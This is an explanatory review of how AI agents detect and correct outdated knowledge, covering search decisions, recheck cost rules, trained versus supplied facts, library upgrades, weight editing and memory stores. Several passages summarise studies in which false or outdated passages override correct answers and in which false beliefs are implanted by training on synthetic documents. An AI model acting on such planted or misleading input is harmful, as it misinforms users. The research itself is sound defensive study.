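| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

Claude searched almost six times as often as GPT-5.3-chat, and searching made its answers slightly less accurate. GPT-5.3-chat gained a lot from its few searches, which suggests it may have skipped others that would have helped. The comparison doesn't show whether it did, because it doesn't include search-assisted answers to the 860 prompts that GPT-5.3-chat answered without searching.

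An operator can partly influence routing through the system prompt, but in a test by Amani and colleagues, the number of searches depended more on the model than on the instructions. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 634 searches to 478 when given the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat went from 140 to 169 when given o4-mini's instructions.

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how good these choices are in *To Call or Not to Call* by running every question with and without search. On 500 requests to describe people, products and other things named in real chats, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without searching, 0.86 when it always searched, and 0.85 when it decided for itself. Choosing the better of the two answers each time would have scored 0.94, with searches on only 39 percent of the questions. Some of that gap is probably luck, because GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run, and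 the better of two attempts will tend to score higher even if search makes no difference.

Searching can also make answers worse. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, it improved 44 percent of the answers that had been poor or middling, but worsened 32 percent of those that had been good. Asking a model whether it needs to search is not a very reliable way to decide. Small classifiers that read the open models' internal activity generally predicted the need for a search better.

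### Predicting how long a fact lasts

A search can help when a fact is obscure, even if it hasn't changed. To judge whether a belief is stale, a system can use the type of fact, its age, how often such facts change, and the wording of the request. Words like "current" and "still" are obvious clues. Wired's question was a stronger clue because it presupposed an event that the model had no record of.

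Researchers first treated deciding when to check a belief as a prediction problem in 2023, when Zhang and Choi trained small language models to estimate how long a statement would stay true (*Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*). "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens", for example, stays true for four years. On questions from real web searches, the predictions were within three years of the true duration 65 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for a baseline that always guessed the average. But some predictions were so far off that the average error was more than eight years.

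Even rough predictions of whether an answer was out of date helped in deciding when to look it up. Zhang and Choi tested a model trained on 2018 answers on questions as of 2021, when nearly half the answers had changed. The model got 17.4 percent right from memory, and a second system that always consulted an updated Wikipedia got 19.6 percent. Using the second system only when the model's answer was predicted to have at least a 50 percent chance of being out of date gave 20.5 percent, with lookups for fewer than half of the questions.

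Their method doesn't account for how long a fact has been true. It treats a mayor three and a half years into a four-year term the same as one elected last week, though the first will probably face an election within months. When a change has a known date, as with the bakery's tax rate, software should use the date instead of a probability.

A simpler approach sorts questions by whether their answers can change. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) collected 4,757 labelled questions and trained a small classifier that scored 0.91 on a measure where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.64. GPT-4.1 scored 0.81. For 400 of the questions, they also recorded whether GPT-4o chose to search. Whether the answer could change predicted its searches much better than any measure they tested of a model's uncertainty. The correlation was 0.77 using the human labels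 and 0.66 using the classifier's predictions, compared with 0.36 for the best uncertainty measure.

A model's uncertainty is generally a poor guide to whether its beliefs are outdated. If every article in the training data names the same president, the model will still give that name with high confidence long after the president has left office.

Some of the classifier's mistakes could lead an agent to skip a check it needs. It labelled "What is the most popular social network in the world?" and "How many works has Stephen King written?" as having permanent answers. It made the opposite mistake about twice as often, for instance with the area of Liechtenstein, but that only causes an unnecessary lookup.

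Change rates can also be estimated from records of past changes. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, followed 11,157 pieces of information through the revision histories of 107 Wikipedia articles. The median lifetime was 43 days for an article's opening sentence, 93 days for a section summary and about ten years for an entry in the fact box. The method counts a large enough difference in wording as a change, so some of the short lifetimes probably reflect rewording rather than new facts.

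Karhade also tested, on artificial data, what happens when a search system marks down old facts. Using one rate for all facts gave a ranking score of 0.015, compared with 0.274 for ignoring age, because the system ranked permanent facts too low. Using separate rates for different kinds of fact brought the score back to 0.260 at best. This is good evidence against a single expiry time for all of an agent's notes, but weaker evidence that learned rates are better than none.

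### Agents' sense of elapsed time

An agent that knows how fast a fact changes still has to notice how much time has passed. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, using conversations in which a user asks again about something the agent has already looked up. They varied the time before the last question and covered subjects from stock prices to published regulations. At least five people judged whether the agent should call a tool again or answer from what it had. The researchers discarded the cases where people were unsure, which left 3,016.

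They compared 18 models with these judgments, using a score on which 50 percent is chance. Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55 percent. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65 percent. Most models called tools more often when given timestamps, in every kind of case, including those where people thought it unnecessary. They also called tools more in longer conversations, so they may have been responding to the number of messages rather than the time elapsed.

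The Qwen3 models' written reasoning mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4 percent of cases. A reminder in the system prompt to "be aware of the time elapsed" had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped a few reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, and training small open models on people's choices helped much more. *ChronoState*, a 2026 paper, feeds elapsed time to a model through a hidden channel instead of the visible prompt, but tests this outside a full agent.

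The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. People's preferences are also only a stand-in for whether the fact had changed. Still, stating the elapsed time barely improved the results. A label such as "last confirmed 275 days ago" may therefore not be enough to make an agent recheck the supplier's minimum order, so it is safer for software to work out whether a check is due.

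### The decision rule

If a check costs *c* and always finds the truth, it pays when the chance *p* that the belief is stale, times the loss *L* from acting on it, is greater than *c*:

*p* · *L* > *c*

For a fact that changes at an average rate λ and was last confirmed a time *t* ago, *p* is 1 − e^(−λt), as in the calendar model. The belief is therefore due for a check once its age passes

*t* = −ln(1 − *c*/*L*) / λ

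Suppose the flour supplier changes its bank account every four years on average, and somebody last confirmed the account six months ago. The chance that the account on file is out of date is about 12 percent. On a €20,000 payment, the expected loss is about €2,350, so a phone call that costs €15 of somebody's time is well worth making.

The shop's opening hours change about once a year. If the courier will be passing the shop anyway, finding it closed costs perhaps €0.50, and looking up the hours costs €0.05. A check then pays only when *p*, the probability that the hours have changed, exceeds 10 percent, which happens about 38 days after the last check. If the courier has to make a special trip, finding the shop closed costs more, so a check pays sooner.

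| Belief | Loss if wrong | Cost of a check | Age at which a check pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier's bank account | €20,000 | €15 | 1.1 days |
| Opening hours, courier passing anyway | €0.50 | €0.05 | 38 days |
| Opening hours, special trip | €15 | €0.05 | 1.2 days |

The last two rows concern the same note in the agent's memory. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with a shipping address that an agent stored 60 days ago. The agent can use the address unchecked to send routine printed documents, but should confirm it before sending something valuable. A fixed time-to-live can't distinguish these cases because it depends only on the note.

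The rule also suggests that ChatGPT should have searched on 3 January, when its knowledge was about 15 months old. Even if a country changes its leader only once in ten years, the name had about a 12 percent chance of being out of date, before considering the user's question. In the test by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.5's searches cost about 0.6 US cents per question searched. At that price, searching is worthwhile if a wrong answer would cost anyone more than five cents.

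An agent can check its beliefs continuously when each check takes very little time or compute. If an agent operates a computer by looking at screenshots, its beliefs can become outdated within seconds. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* that such an agent acts on average 6.5 seconds after it last looked at the screen, and a dialog box can appear in the meantime. Most agents also pause for a fixed time after each action, which may be too short for a slow page and wasteful for a fast one. Su and colleagues had a very small model monitor the screen and alert the main agent when something relevant changed or the page was ready. This cut wasted time by 53 percent on 100 desktop tasks, with about the same success rate.

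### Checks that miss some changes

The clerk who answers the phone at the flour supplier may read the old account number from an outdated file. Let *s* be the probability that a check reveals a change that has really happened. The check then prevents only that share of the expected loss, so it pays when

*p* · *s* · *L* > *c*

If *s* is 90 percent, the call is still worth about €2,115. But a reassuring answer doesn't bring the risk to zero. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the account is stale after the clerk confirms it is

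*p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*)

or about 1.3 percent, assuming that the clerk never reports a change that hasn't happened. On a €20,000 payment, that leaves an expected loss of about €263. A second call is worth making, and so is a third, but not a fourth. This holds only if the calls fail independently. Three calls to a clerk with the same outdated file are worth little more than one.

False alarms also make checking less worthwhile. If a check wrongly reports a change with probability *f*, and the delay from each false alarm causes a loss of *F*, the check is worth making when *p* · *s* · *L* exceeds *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *F*.

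The example so far has assumed that the agent must pay somebody, but it can also hold the payment. Suppose holding it costs €100 in late fees. After one reassuring call, the expected loss from paying is still €263, so the agent should not pay yet. After a second independent call, the expected loss falls to about €27, and the agent can pay. If only the first clerk is available, calling can't justify the payment and is useful only because it might reveal the new account number.

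Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this for an agent that can only go ahead or decline. As the stakes rise, the best first step can move from acting at once to checking first, and then to declining without a check. Checking is pointless at that last stage because the check is too unreliable for even a favorable result to justify the action. The researchers built these calculations into a program that reviews an agent's proposed actions. In simulated tasks, it spent 34 percent less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither let a harmful action through.

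### When the change rate is wrong

An operator will rarely know λ precisely. The table shows how much this imprecision matters for the two beliefs, using the same losses and costs as before.

| Average time between changes | Bank account: expected loss six months after confirmation | Opening hours: age at which a check pays, courier passing anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 years | €494 | 2.1 years |
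| 4 years | €2,350 | 154 days |
| 1 year | €7,869 | 38 days |
| 3 months | €17,293 | 10 days |

For the bank account, every row leads to the same decision. The €15 call is worthwhile unless the supplier changes banks less than once in about 660 years. For the opening hours, the right interval varies widely, but a mistake costs little. If the hours really change every three months and the agent waits 38 days, the expected loss per trip reaches about €0.17, compared with €0.05 for a check. An agent that plans thousands of trips should estimate more carefully how often the hours change.

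The dangerous error is setting the rate of change to zero. If a classifier labels the bank account as permanent, *p* is zero and the agent will never check it, however large the payment. A short record with no changes can lead to the same mistake. Suppose the bakery has dealt with ten suppliers for two years and none has changed banks. By a standard statistical rule, the upper 95 percent limit on the rate after those 20 supplier-years is about 3/20 per year, or one change per supplier every seven years. At that rate, the expected loss after six months is still more than €1,400.

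A borrowed rate can also be too high, which makes the agent check too often. *Fortunate Recall* (2026), a paper on agent memory, lists decay rates that reduce the weight of different kinds of notes as they age. The rate for "logistical context" is 0.008 per hour, a half-life of about four days. An operator who mistook this for a change rate would have the agent recheck the opening hours every 13 hours instead of every 38 days.

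The rate may also fall as a fact gets older. In all of Karhade's Wikipedia groups that had changes, and in nine of ten groups of simulated medical records, information that had already lasted a long time was less likely to be replaced. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, which doctors give in courses that end. This pattern can arise even if each fact has a constant rate, because the fast-changing ones drop out first and the survivors are mostly slow-changing. Either way, it helps to know how long a fact had been true when somebody last confirmed it. If that age is *a*, the chance that the fact has changed in the time *t* since then is

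1 − exp[(*a*/τ)^κ − ((*a* + *t*)/τ)^κ]

where τ sets the timescale and a κ below 1 means that older facts are more stable. With κ at 0.5 and τ at two years, accounts last four years on average, as before. Six months after confirmation, an account that was brand new when confirmed has a 39 percent chance of being stale, while one that was already six years old has a 7 percent chance. The constant rate gave 12 percent for both. The bakery should still call about either account before paying €20,000, but for a €150 order the €15 call is worth making only for the newer one.

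## When supplied facts contradict what the model learned

Looking up a fact helps only if the agent uses it. When a document in the context contradicts what a model learned in training, the model may follow the document, stick to its training, or mix the two. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini the documentation for "unique_values", a new function in the Python library NumPy, and asked for a program that used it. The model instead called the older function "unique" and stored the result in a variable named "unique_values".

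Following the document is right if the world has changed since training, but it may be wrong if the document contains an error or is itself out of date. A model that accepts every document will therefore do very well in tests built on real changes and very badly in tests built on false statements.

### False statements about known facts

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) collected 3,629 questions about dated news events. For each one, a language model wrote three passages: one supporting the correct answer, one supporting a plausible false answer, and one that left the question open. Six models then answered the questions with one passage at a time. When GPT-5.1 was given the passage supporting the false answer and could also use its own knowledge, it gave that answer for 42.7 percent of events before its knowledge cutoff and 92.0 percent of events after it, about which it had learned nothing.

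The instructions mattered almost as much. Under one prompt, the models had to check whether the passage was reliable, then answer from it or decline. On events before the cutoff, this prompt raised GPT-5.1's rate of false answers to 74.8 percent, and o4-mini's from 33.9 to 87.0 percent. With true passages, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92.3 to 62.5 percent, mostly because it declined to answer. Lai and Huang attribute the extra false answers to the part of the prompt that gave the passage priority. A different prompt, with a warning about misleading passages and priority for the model's own knowledge, restored at least 82 percent of the correct answers lost under the checking prompt, and accuracy with true passages barely changed.

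Telling an agent to trust its own knowledge could backfire when that knowledge is out of date, because the agent would probably resist true updates too, such as a new tax rate. The test used past events, where a true passage usually agrees with what the model knows, so it doesn't show what happens when a true passage replaces something that was correct when the model learned it. The bakery's operator can avoid this problem with a narrower instruction, such as "for tax rates, use the figure in the latest notice".

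*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models by giving them statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asking them to name the capital. Larger models tended to answer from what they had learned. In 17 of the models, this was also more likely for countries that people mention often, which suggests that repetition in training makes a fact harder to displace. A fluent passage of about 120 tokens supporting the false capital swayed every model more than the bare statement did. But rewording the question alone could change how often a model relied on its training by up to 95 percentage points, so an operator has to test a model with the wording the agent will meet in use.

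The conflict can also have little effect. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) found that when models only had to turn supplied data into text, false data lowered the ratings they received by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. With a different model as the judge, the effect was three to four times as large.

### Facts that changed

If a fact changed before the cutoff, a model may have learned both versions. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examines cases where a model can produce the newer fact but gives the older one by default. According to a summary in *ViAdminShift* (2026), four open models preferred the previous holder of a position in 4 to 10 percent of the changes tested. Adding one line with the date led the models to name the current holder in 61 to 81 percent of those cases. A date in the prompt can therefore help a model choose between the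 two versions, even though it often fails to change the model's underlying assumption about the year.

Documents are less persuasive to models about facts that change regularly than about facts that never change, according to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), which restates experiments from 2024. This is a problem because operators most need to update the facts that change.

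An outdated document can also override newer training. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested models on reversals in medicine, law, policy and software. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92 percent of the questions correctly without a document, but a single outdated one overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. The effect was weaker in software, where 17 to 35 percent of correct answers were overturned. An agent with an old manual in its context can therefore answer less accurately than one with no manual.

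Date stamps help only if they record the right date. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page. Each version carried the time of its last revision and a supposed download date, which has no bearing on which text is newer. When the researchers swapped only the download dates, so that the older version's matched the date in the question, five open models lost between 38 and 51 percentage points of accuracy. Telling the models to ignore the download date made almost no difference.

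GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost at most 2.3 points in a smaller version of this test, so the strongest models may no longer have the problem. For cheaper models, software should choose the version in force on the date asked about and show the model only that one. In the same study, this raised accuracy on questions about the earlier date by 15 to 31 points compared with showing both versions.

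### Calls to retired functions

Software is a good place to study these conflicts because researchers can test a model's code by running it, and because outdated practices persist there. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that developers eventually replace only 22 percent of their calls to deprecated functions, which a library's makers advise against using and may remove. As a result, the public code that models learn from keeps the old calls for years.

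Ashik and colleagues tested 11 models on 270 changes to Python libraries that came after the models' cutoffs. Some functions had a recommended replacement, some had changed their parameters, and some were new. When the models had only a short description of the change, 75 percent of their programs made some use of it, and 43 percent of those ran. Full documentation raised these averages to 93 and 66 percent.

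GPT-4o mini was the strongest of the 11 models. It wrote programs that used the update and ran for 153 of the 270 changes when given the description, and for 195 when given the documentation. When it also had to reason first and check its program against the documentation afterwards, it succeeded on 215.

Changed parameters caused the most trouble. The function keeps its name, so a model can call the right function with the old parameters. Among the programs that still failed after self-checking, some ignored the update, some used only the old function, and 12 percent of those that had not properly adopted the change mixed old and new calls.

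These models all had cutoffs in 2023, and nearly half of the remaining crashes were unrelated to the update. But agents with newer models still struggle when a change affects a whole project. Luo, He and colleagues (*Update from Hell*, 2026) built a benchmark from 203 real library upgrades in five programming ecosystems. An agent is given a working project and told to move one library to a newer version. It has an hour to change the code, and hidden tests then check the result. In one task, the function "glob.sync" has been renamed "globSync", and the agent must find the places that use the old name.

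GPT-5.5 completed 100 of the 203 upgrades when run in Copilot CLI, a coding agent from GitHub. Claude Opus 4.8 completed at most 88, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 57. Every combination of model and agent software failed on the same 65 tasks. Newer models would probably do better.

The most common fault, in 36.5 percent of failed runs, was an incomplete migration. One library had changed its ID numbers to a wider numeric type. Two GPT-5.5 agents updated the code that called the library but left a helper function that converted the numbers back to the old type, so each project used both types.

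Opening the documentation did not reliably lead to success. The best combination consulted it in only 18 of 203 runs, while GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex consulted it in 97 and solved 99 tasks. Both worked mostly by reading the installed library's code and running tests. When Luo and colleagues added instructions to read the migration guide, search the whole project for affected code and test the changes, the best combination solved about 115 tasks and GPT-5.5 in Codex solved about 105.

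### Getting the update to the agent

Documentation can be in the context from the start, or the agent can fetch it. Vercel, which develops the web framework Next.js, compared these options in *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* (January 2026). The tasks required Next.js 16 functions that were missing from the models' training data.

One option was a "skill", a package of instructions and documents that the agent can open when it decides it needs them. The other was AGENTS.md, a text file that the agent's software includes in the context at every step. Vercel put an index of the documentation in that file, with an instruction to prefer the documents to what the model learned in training. The agent still had to open the individual documentation files.

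Google ran a similar test for Gemini's software development kit, the library through which programs call the model. *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026) used 117 programming requests and counted a program as a failure if it used one of Google's old kits. The article charts the best result with the skill, and The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap* gives it as a number.

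| Test | Without the update | How the agent got it | With the update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ashik and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | 57% (short description only) | Full documentation in the prompt | 72% |
| Vercel | 53% | Skill, opened if the agent chose | 53% |
| Vercel | 53% | Skill, with an instruction to open it | 79% |
| Vercel | 53% | Index always in the context | 100% |
| Schmid and McDonald, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28% | Skill, with a tool for fetching documentation | 97% |

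The rows measure different things, so only the three from Vercel can be compared with one another. Google's test did not require the program to work. Both companies benefit when agents write good code for their products, and both were promoting something developers could install.

In 56 percent of cases, Vercel's agents never opened the optional skill, which explains why it made no difference. Telling agents to open it helped, but the wording mattered. Agents told that they "must" use the skill sometimes missed changes needed elsewhere in the project, while agents told to explore the project first did better. Vercel's percentages are consistent with a test of 19 tasks. If so, the index beat the instructed skill by only four tasks, which could be luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the index's lead over the optional skill, which was 19 tasks to 10.

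Google's skill probably did better because every request was about Gemini and the agent had only two tools, one of which opened the skill. Older Gemini 2.5 models gained much less from the skill.

An installed skill can also become outdated. Schmid and McDonald warn that users have to update their skills by hand, and that old copies could end up "doing more harm than good". Next.js has since addressed this by shipping the documentation inside the software. Next.js (2026) announced in March that new projects would come with documentation matching their version. From version 16.3, according to Next.js, the development program adds a pointer to these files when it detects a coding agent, beginning "This is NOT the Next.js you know". Vercel withdrew its earlier skills about the framework's functions and kept those for jobs with several steps. The documentation now changes with the code, much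 as a cockpit database takes effect on the same day as the changes it describes.

Search can find changes that nobody has supplied to the agent, but a result may describe a different version from the one installed. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) describes a coding assistant that could search the internet but still failed to find the right call to a mathematical function for the library version in use. Ashik and colleagues cite a test in which retrieving documentation improved success with unfamiliar functions in the language Rust by up to 13.5 percent.

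### Changing the weights

An operator who can train the model might prefer to correct the fact in the model itself. Editing methods find the weights that link a subject to an answer and adjust them to produce a new answer, but other answers depend on the same fact.

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates this with the musician Prince. If an edit gives Prince a different sibling, the model's answer to "What is the profession of Prince's sibling?" should change too. Its answer to who the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records is should also change, because Prince founded the label. The name it gives for Prince's mother should stay the same. *SUIT* (2025) reports how AlphaEdit, a leading method, performed on 100 such edits.

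| What the question tests | Correct after the edit |
| --- | --- |
| The new fact, under another name for the subject | 100% |
| A further fact about the new answer, such as the sibling's profession | 48% |
| Facts that follow logically from the new one | 21% |
| The new fact, reached through another subject, such as the record company | 0% |
| Unrelated facts about the subject, such as Prince's mother | 60% |

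A likely reason is that a model doesn't store the identity of Prince's sibling in a single place that it uses for every related answer. Training on many texts builds separate associations, and the model may answer a question about the record company using weights that the edit didn't change. Similarly, an edited model might give the bakery the new tax rate when asked for it but still use the old one to calculate an invoice.

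Training on many documents works better. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.3 70B one false fact at a time, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. For each fact, they generated 40,000 varied documents consistent with it and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web texts to keep the model from mentioning it where it wasn't relevant. The trained models generally used the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and defended it in arguments. AlphaEdit did poorly in the same tests. Facts supplied in a prompt also shaped the model's work, but the model often abandoned them when challenged.

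Training and editing both work less well when the new fact is implausible. Slocum and colleagues had less success with claims that contradict basic science. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), some models recalled a new fact while reasoning, labelled it "fictional" and went back to the old one, much as Gemini 3 did with the date. One of the test facts was that Japan's official language is Swedish. A more plausible change, such as a tax rise of one percentage point, should be easier to teach.

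A deeply trained fact can also go stale, and the model may then favor it over a correct notice. A fact in the prompt is easier to withdraw and trace. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), when an unmodified model went along with a supplied fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source.

Waiting for the developer's next model avoids this work but takes time. According to a Google engineer's talk, summarised in Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*, developers release a model six to twelve months after freezing its training data. Claude Fable 5.2 took less than five months, which is still too slow for a tax rise announced in November that takes effect in January.

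### What each method costs

Text that stays in the context takes up space at every step. Vercel cut its index from 40 to 8 kilobytes without losing accuracy, but 8 kilobytes is still roughly 2,000 tokens. Over a 500-step task, the model would process about a million tokens of index.

| Method | Main cost | Suitable change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short text always in the context | Space at every step, and somebody must remove it later | A few facts that affect most tasks, such as the tax rate |
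| Index in the context, documents in files | A smaller amount of space, plus time to open files | A large manual tied to a version, such as the bank's payment interface |
| Skill that the agent may open | Little until opened, but the agent may never open it | A procedure that somebody starts by name, such as moving to a new interface |
| Search | Time and a fee for each query, and possibly the wrong version | Facts that nobody can list in advance, such as a shop's opening hours |
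| Training on many documents | Tens of thousands of texts per fact, and a model the operator can train | A lasting change with many consequences |
| Editing the weights | Little computation, but damage to other facts | At most a simple substitution, such as one function name for another |
| A newer model | Months of waiting, then testing | Many small changes across many subjects |

The bakery can also catch mistakes in its payment requests by testing them. If the bank offers a test mode, software can send each new kind of request there first, and a request in the old format will fail before any money moves. The bakery can't test the tax rate this way, because an invoice charging 20 percent is as well formed as one charging 21.

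## Revising an agent's memory when new evidence arrives

An agent's notes are much easier to correct than a model's weights, because software can edit or delete a note directly. The hard part is working out which notes a new piece of information affects.

In a typical memory system, a language model picks out statements worth keeping after a conversation or task. Software turns each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Many systems then compare the new statement with the closest existing notes. In *FadeMem* (2026), for example, a language model decides whether the two are compatible, contradict each other, or overlap because one is more general. If they contradict, the software gives the older note less weight. When the agent later needs a fact, the software converts its question into an embedding and adds the closest notes,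 often about five, to the context.

This kind of search does not rank current facts above outdated ones. The question "Which account do we pay the flour supplier into?" includes the supplier's name but not the account number, so the old note and the new one match it about equally well. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measures how often the outdated version comes first, using 892 facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for. On the 468 facts reserved for testing, embedding search put an outdated version first 53 percent of the time, and keyword search 59 percent.

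### Letting the latest note win

Sorting notes by date can correct the search results, but a model may still answer incorrectly. In the second row of the table, Murshed's software took the two closest notes and put the newer one first. In the third, it overwrote the old note as soon as a new one about the same fact arrived. Two models then answered from the top five notes.

| Method | First note is current | Qwen2.5 14B correct | GLM-4.6 correct | Qwen2.5 14B, years shown | GLM-4.6, years shown |
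| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity only | 46.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Newer note first | 92.5% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Overwrite the old note | 97.2% | 97.9% | 97.4% | 97.9% | 97.0% |

Sorting made Qwen's answers worse because the old note was still in its context and, without dates, only the order of the notes could suggest which was newer. When Murshed reversed the order, sorting helped Qwen. Showing the year beside each note worked almost as well as overwriting, so it is an easy first step for the bakery, provided the dates record when each fact applied.

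Smaller models can choose the old version of a fact even when told which version is newer. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (October 2026) gave two models sets of four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers were newer. When the set contained the latest version of a fact and three unrelated statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the old version replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6 percent for Qwen2.5 7B and 87.8 percent for Qwen3 14B. In every wrong answer, the model gave the old value.

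Training may explain part of this. The updates were invented, such as the claim that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the old values often matched what the models had learned. Models should more readily accept a supplier's new account number, which doesn't contradict their training. A newer model also made this mistake less often. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 306 questions with all the necessary evidence in its context. It failed 36, and two judge models agreed that it had used an outdated state in 16 of those, or about 5 percent of the 306. Agents that have to act on a fact may do worse. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports 55 difficult episodes in which the notes retrieved for a tool-using agent included the latest value. The agent acted on that value in only 30 of them.

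*Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (Reddy and Challaram, 2026) splits answering a question from memory into two steps. The model first lists every retrieved statement that answers the question, with its version number, and then software picks the statement with the highest number. This raised GPT-4o mini's average accuracy from 67 to 78 percent with the same retrieved statements. Most of the gain came from making the list, since letting the model make the final pick lowered accuracy by only two points. On chat histories with dates instead of version numbers, the method got 26 of 45 questions right, compared with 29 for simply asking the model. It therefore suits records with explicit versions, such as the bakery's numbered notices.

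Overwriting an old note prevents the model from confusing it with the new one, but the software must recognise that both notes describe the same fact. Murshed's exact name matching put a current note first 97.2 percent of the time when every note repeated the full name. When later notes used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, the figure fell to 16.9 percent. Looser matching, applied to both the notes and the question, raised it to 83.1 percent. The bakery's notes may call the same company "Peeters BV", "Peeters" or "the mill", so the bakery could avoid the problem by putting a supplier number in every note.

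Existing memory products don't always apply the updates they record. On 150 of the facts, the memory system Graphiti marked 157 of 179 replaced statements as invalid, but its default search didn't use the marks. Its first result was current 35 percent of the time, and 83 percent once Murshed made the search use them. Another method, ERASE, edits old notes when a new one arrives. With a small model making the decisions, it also deleted notes about unrelated people and companies, and for 13 percent of the facts the search results contained no version of the fact. Before relying on such a product, an operator should change a few facts and check that searches return the new values and that related notes are still there.

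### When the latest statement is wrong or narrower

Suppose the bakery's notes contain the flour supplier's usual bank account, and in December the supplier asks the bakery to pay for one Christmas order into a subsidiary's account. Under a fixed "latest wins" rule, the subsidiary's account replaces the usual one, and January's payment goes to the wrong company. *MemConflict* (2026) treats such cases as conditional conflicts, in which a system must recover the condition under which each value applies. The agent needs to keep both accounts and record which payments each one is for.

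Software that always uses the latest note would apply January's tax rate in December if the note about the new rate arrived early. It should first discard notes that don't yet apply or that cover a different order, then choose the latest of the rest.

The latest statement can also be wrong. An employee may mistype a digit or forward a letter from two years ago, which arrives last but describes the oldest state. An agent that always accepts the latest statement would also accept a forged letter. *MoM* (2026) tested conflicts in which two reports gave different locations for an object, with no sign of which was newer or more reliable. A store that keeps only the last report has an even chance of being right. The MoM system kept both and flagged the conflict until a later check settled it, after which 97.9 percent of its answers were correct. For a store that kept all the text without recording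 which report was right, the figure was 57.1 percent.

The conflict-resolution program in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) made 68 and 45 percent fewer wrong overwrites than "latest wins" on two benchmarks, but its caution also left more cases undecided. That is a good trade-off for a bank account, because the owner can settle an open question with a phone call.

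### Changes that nobody states

A user who writes "I no longer cycle to work" corrects the assistant's notes directly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies changes that a user only implies. In its example, a user who cycles to work every day asks for advice on gear, and months later mentions breaking a leg playing basketball. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant that then suggests a bike route has failed to infer that the user probably can't ride.

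Software that looks for opposing words would miss most such changes. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), a detector of that kind flagged only 18 percent of the sets of notes that contained a conflict.

STALE, a benchmark from May 2026, contains 400 scenarios, each set in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, both messages concern the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one thing affects another, as in the example of the leg and the commute. Each scenario has three questions, for a total of 1,200. The table averages the results from the two halves.

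| Test | Question in the cycling case | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.4 | CUPMem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing the change | Does the user still cycle to work? | 80.5% | 59.0% | 22.0% | 90.0% |
| Rejecting an outdated assumption | Since the user rides every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 22.0% | 3.8% | 2.0% | 76.5% |
| Acting on the new state | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | 63.0% | 31.0% | 23.0% | 37.5% |
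| Overall | | 55.2% | 31.3% | 15.7% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the nine models. Every model had both messages in its context, so a failed search can't explain the errors. Indirect changes were harder. On the first test, Gemini scored 92 percent when both messages concerned the same thing and 69 percent when they concerned different things.

The middle row matters most for an agent that takes instructions, because people build assumptions into their requests. An owner who writes "pay Peeters into the usual account" assumes that account is still right. A model that would notice the account had changed if asked about it may still carry out the request.

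A perfect score may not be a sensible goal. In one scenario, a user who has grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. The model is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. Similarly, someone with a broken leg may still want the bike serviced. Experts reviewed every scenario, and such ambiguities can hardly explain a score of 2 percent, but they could explain some of Gemini's errors.

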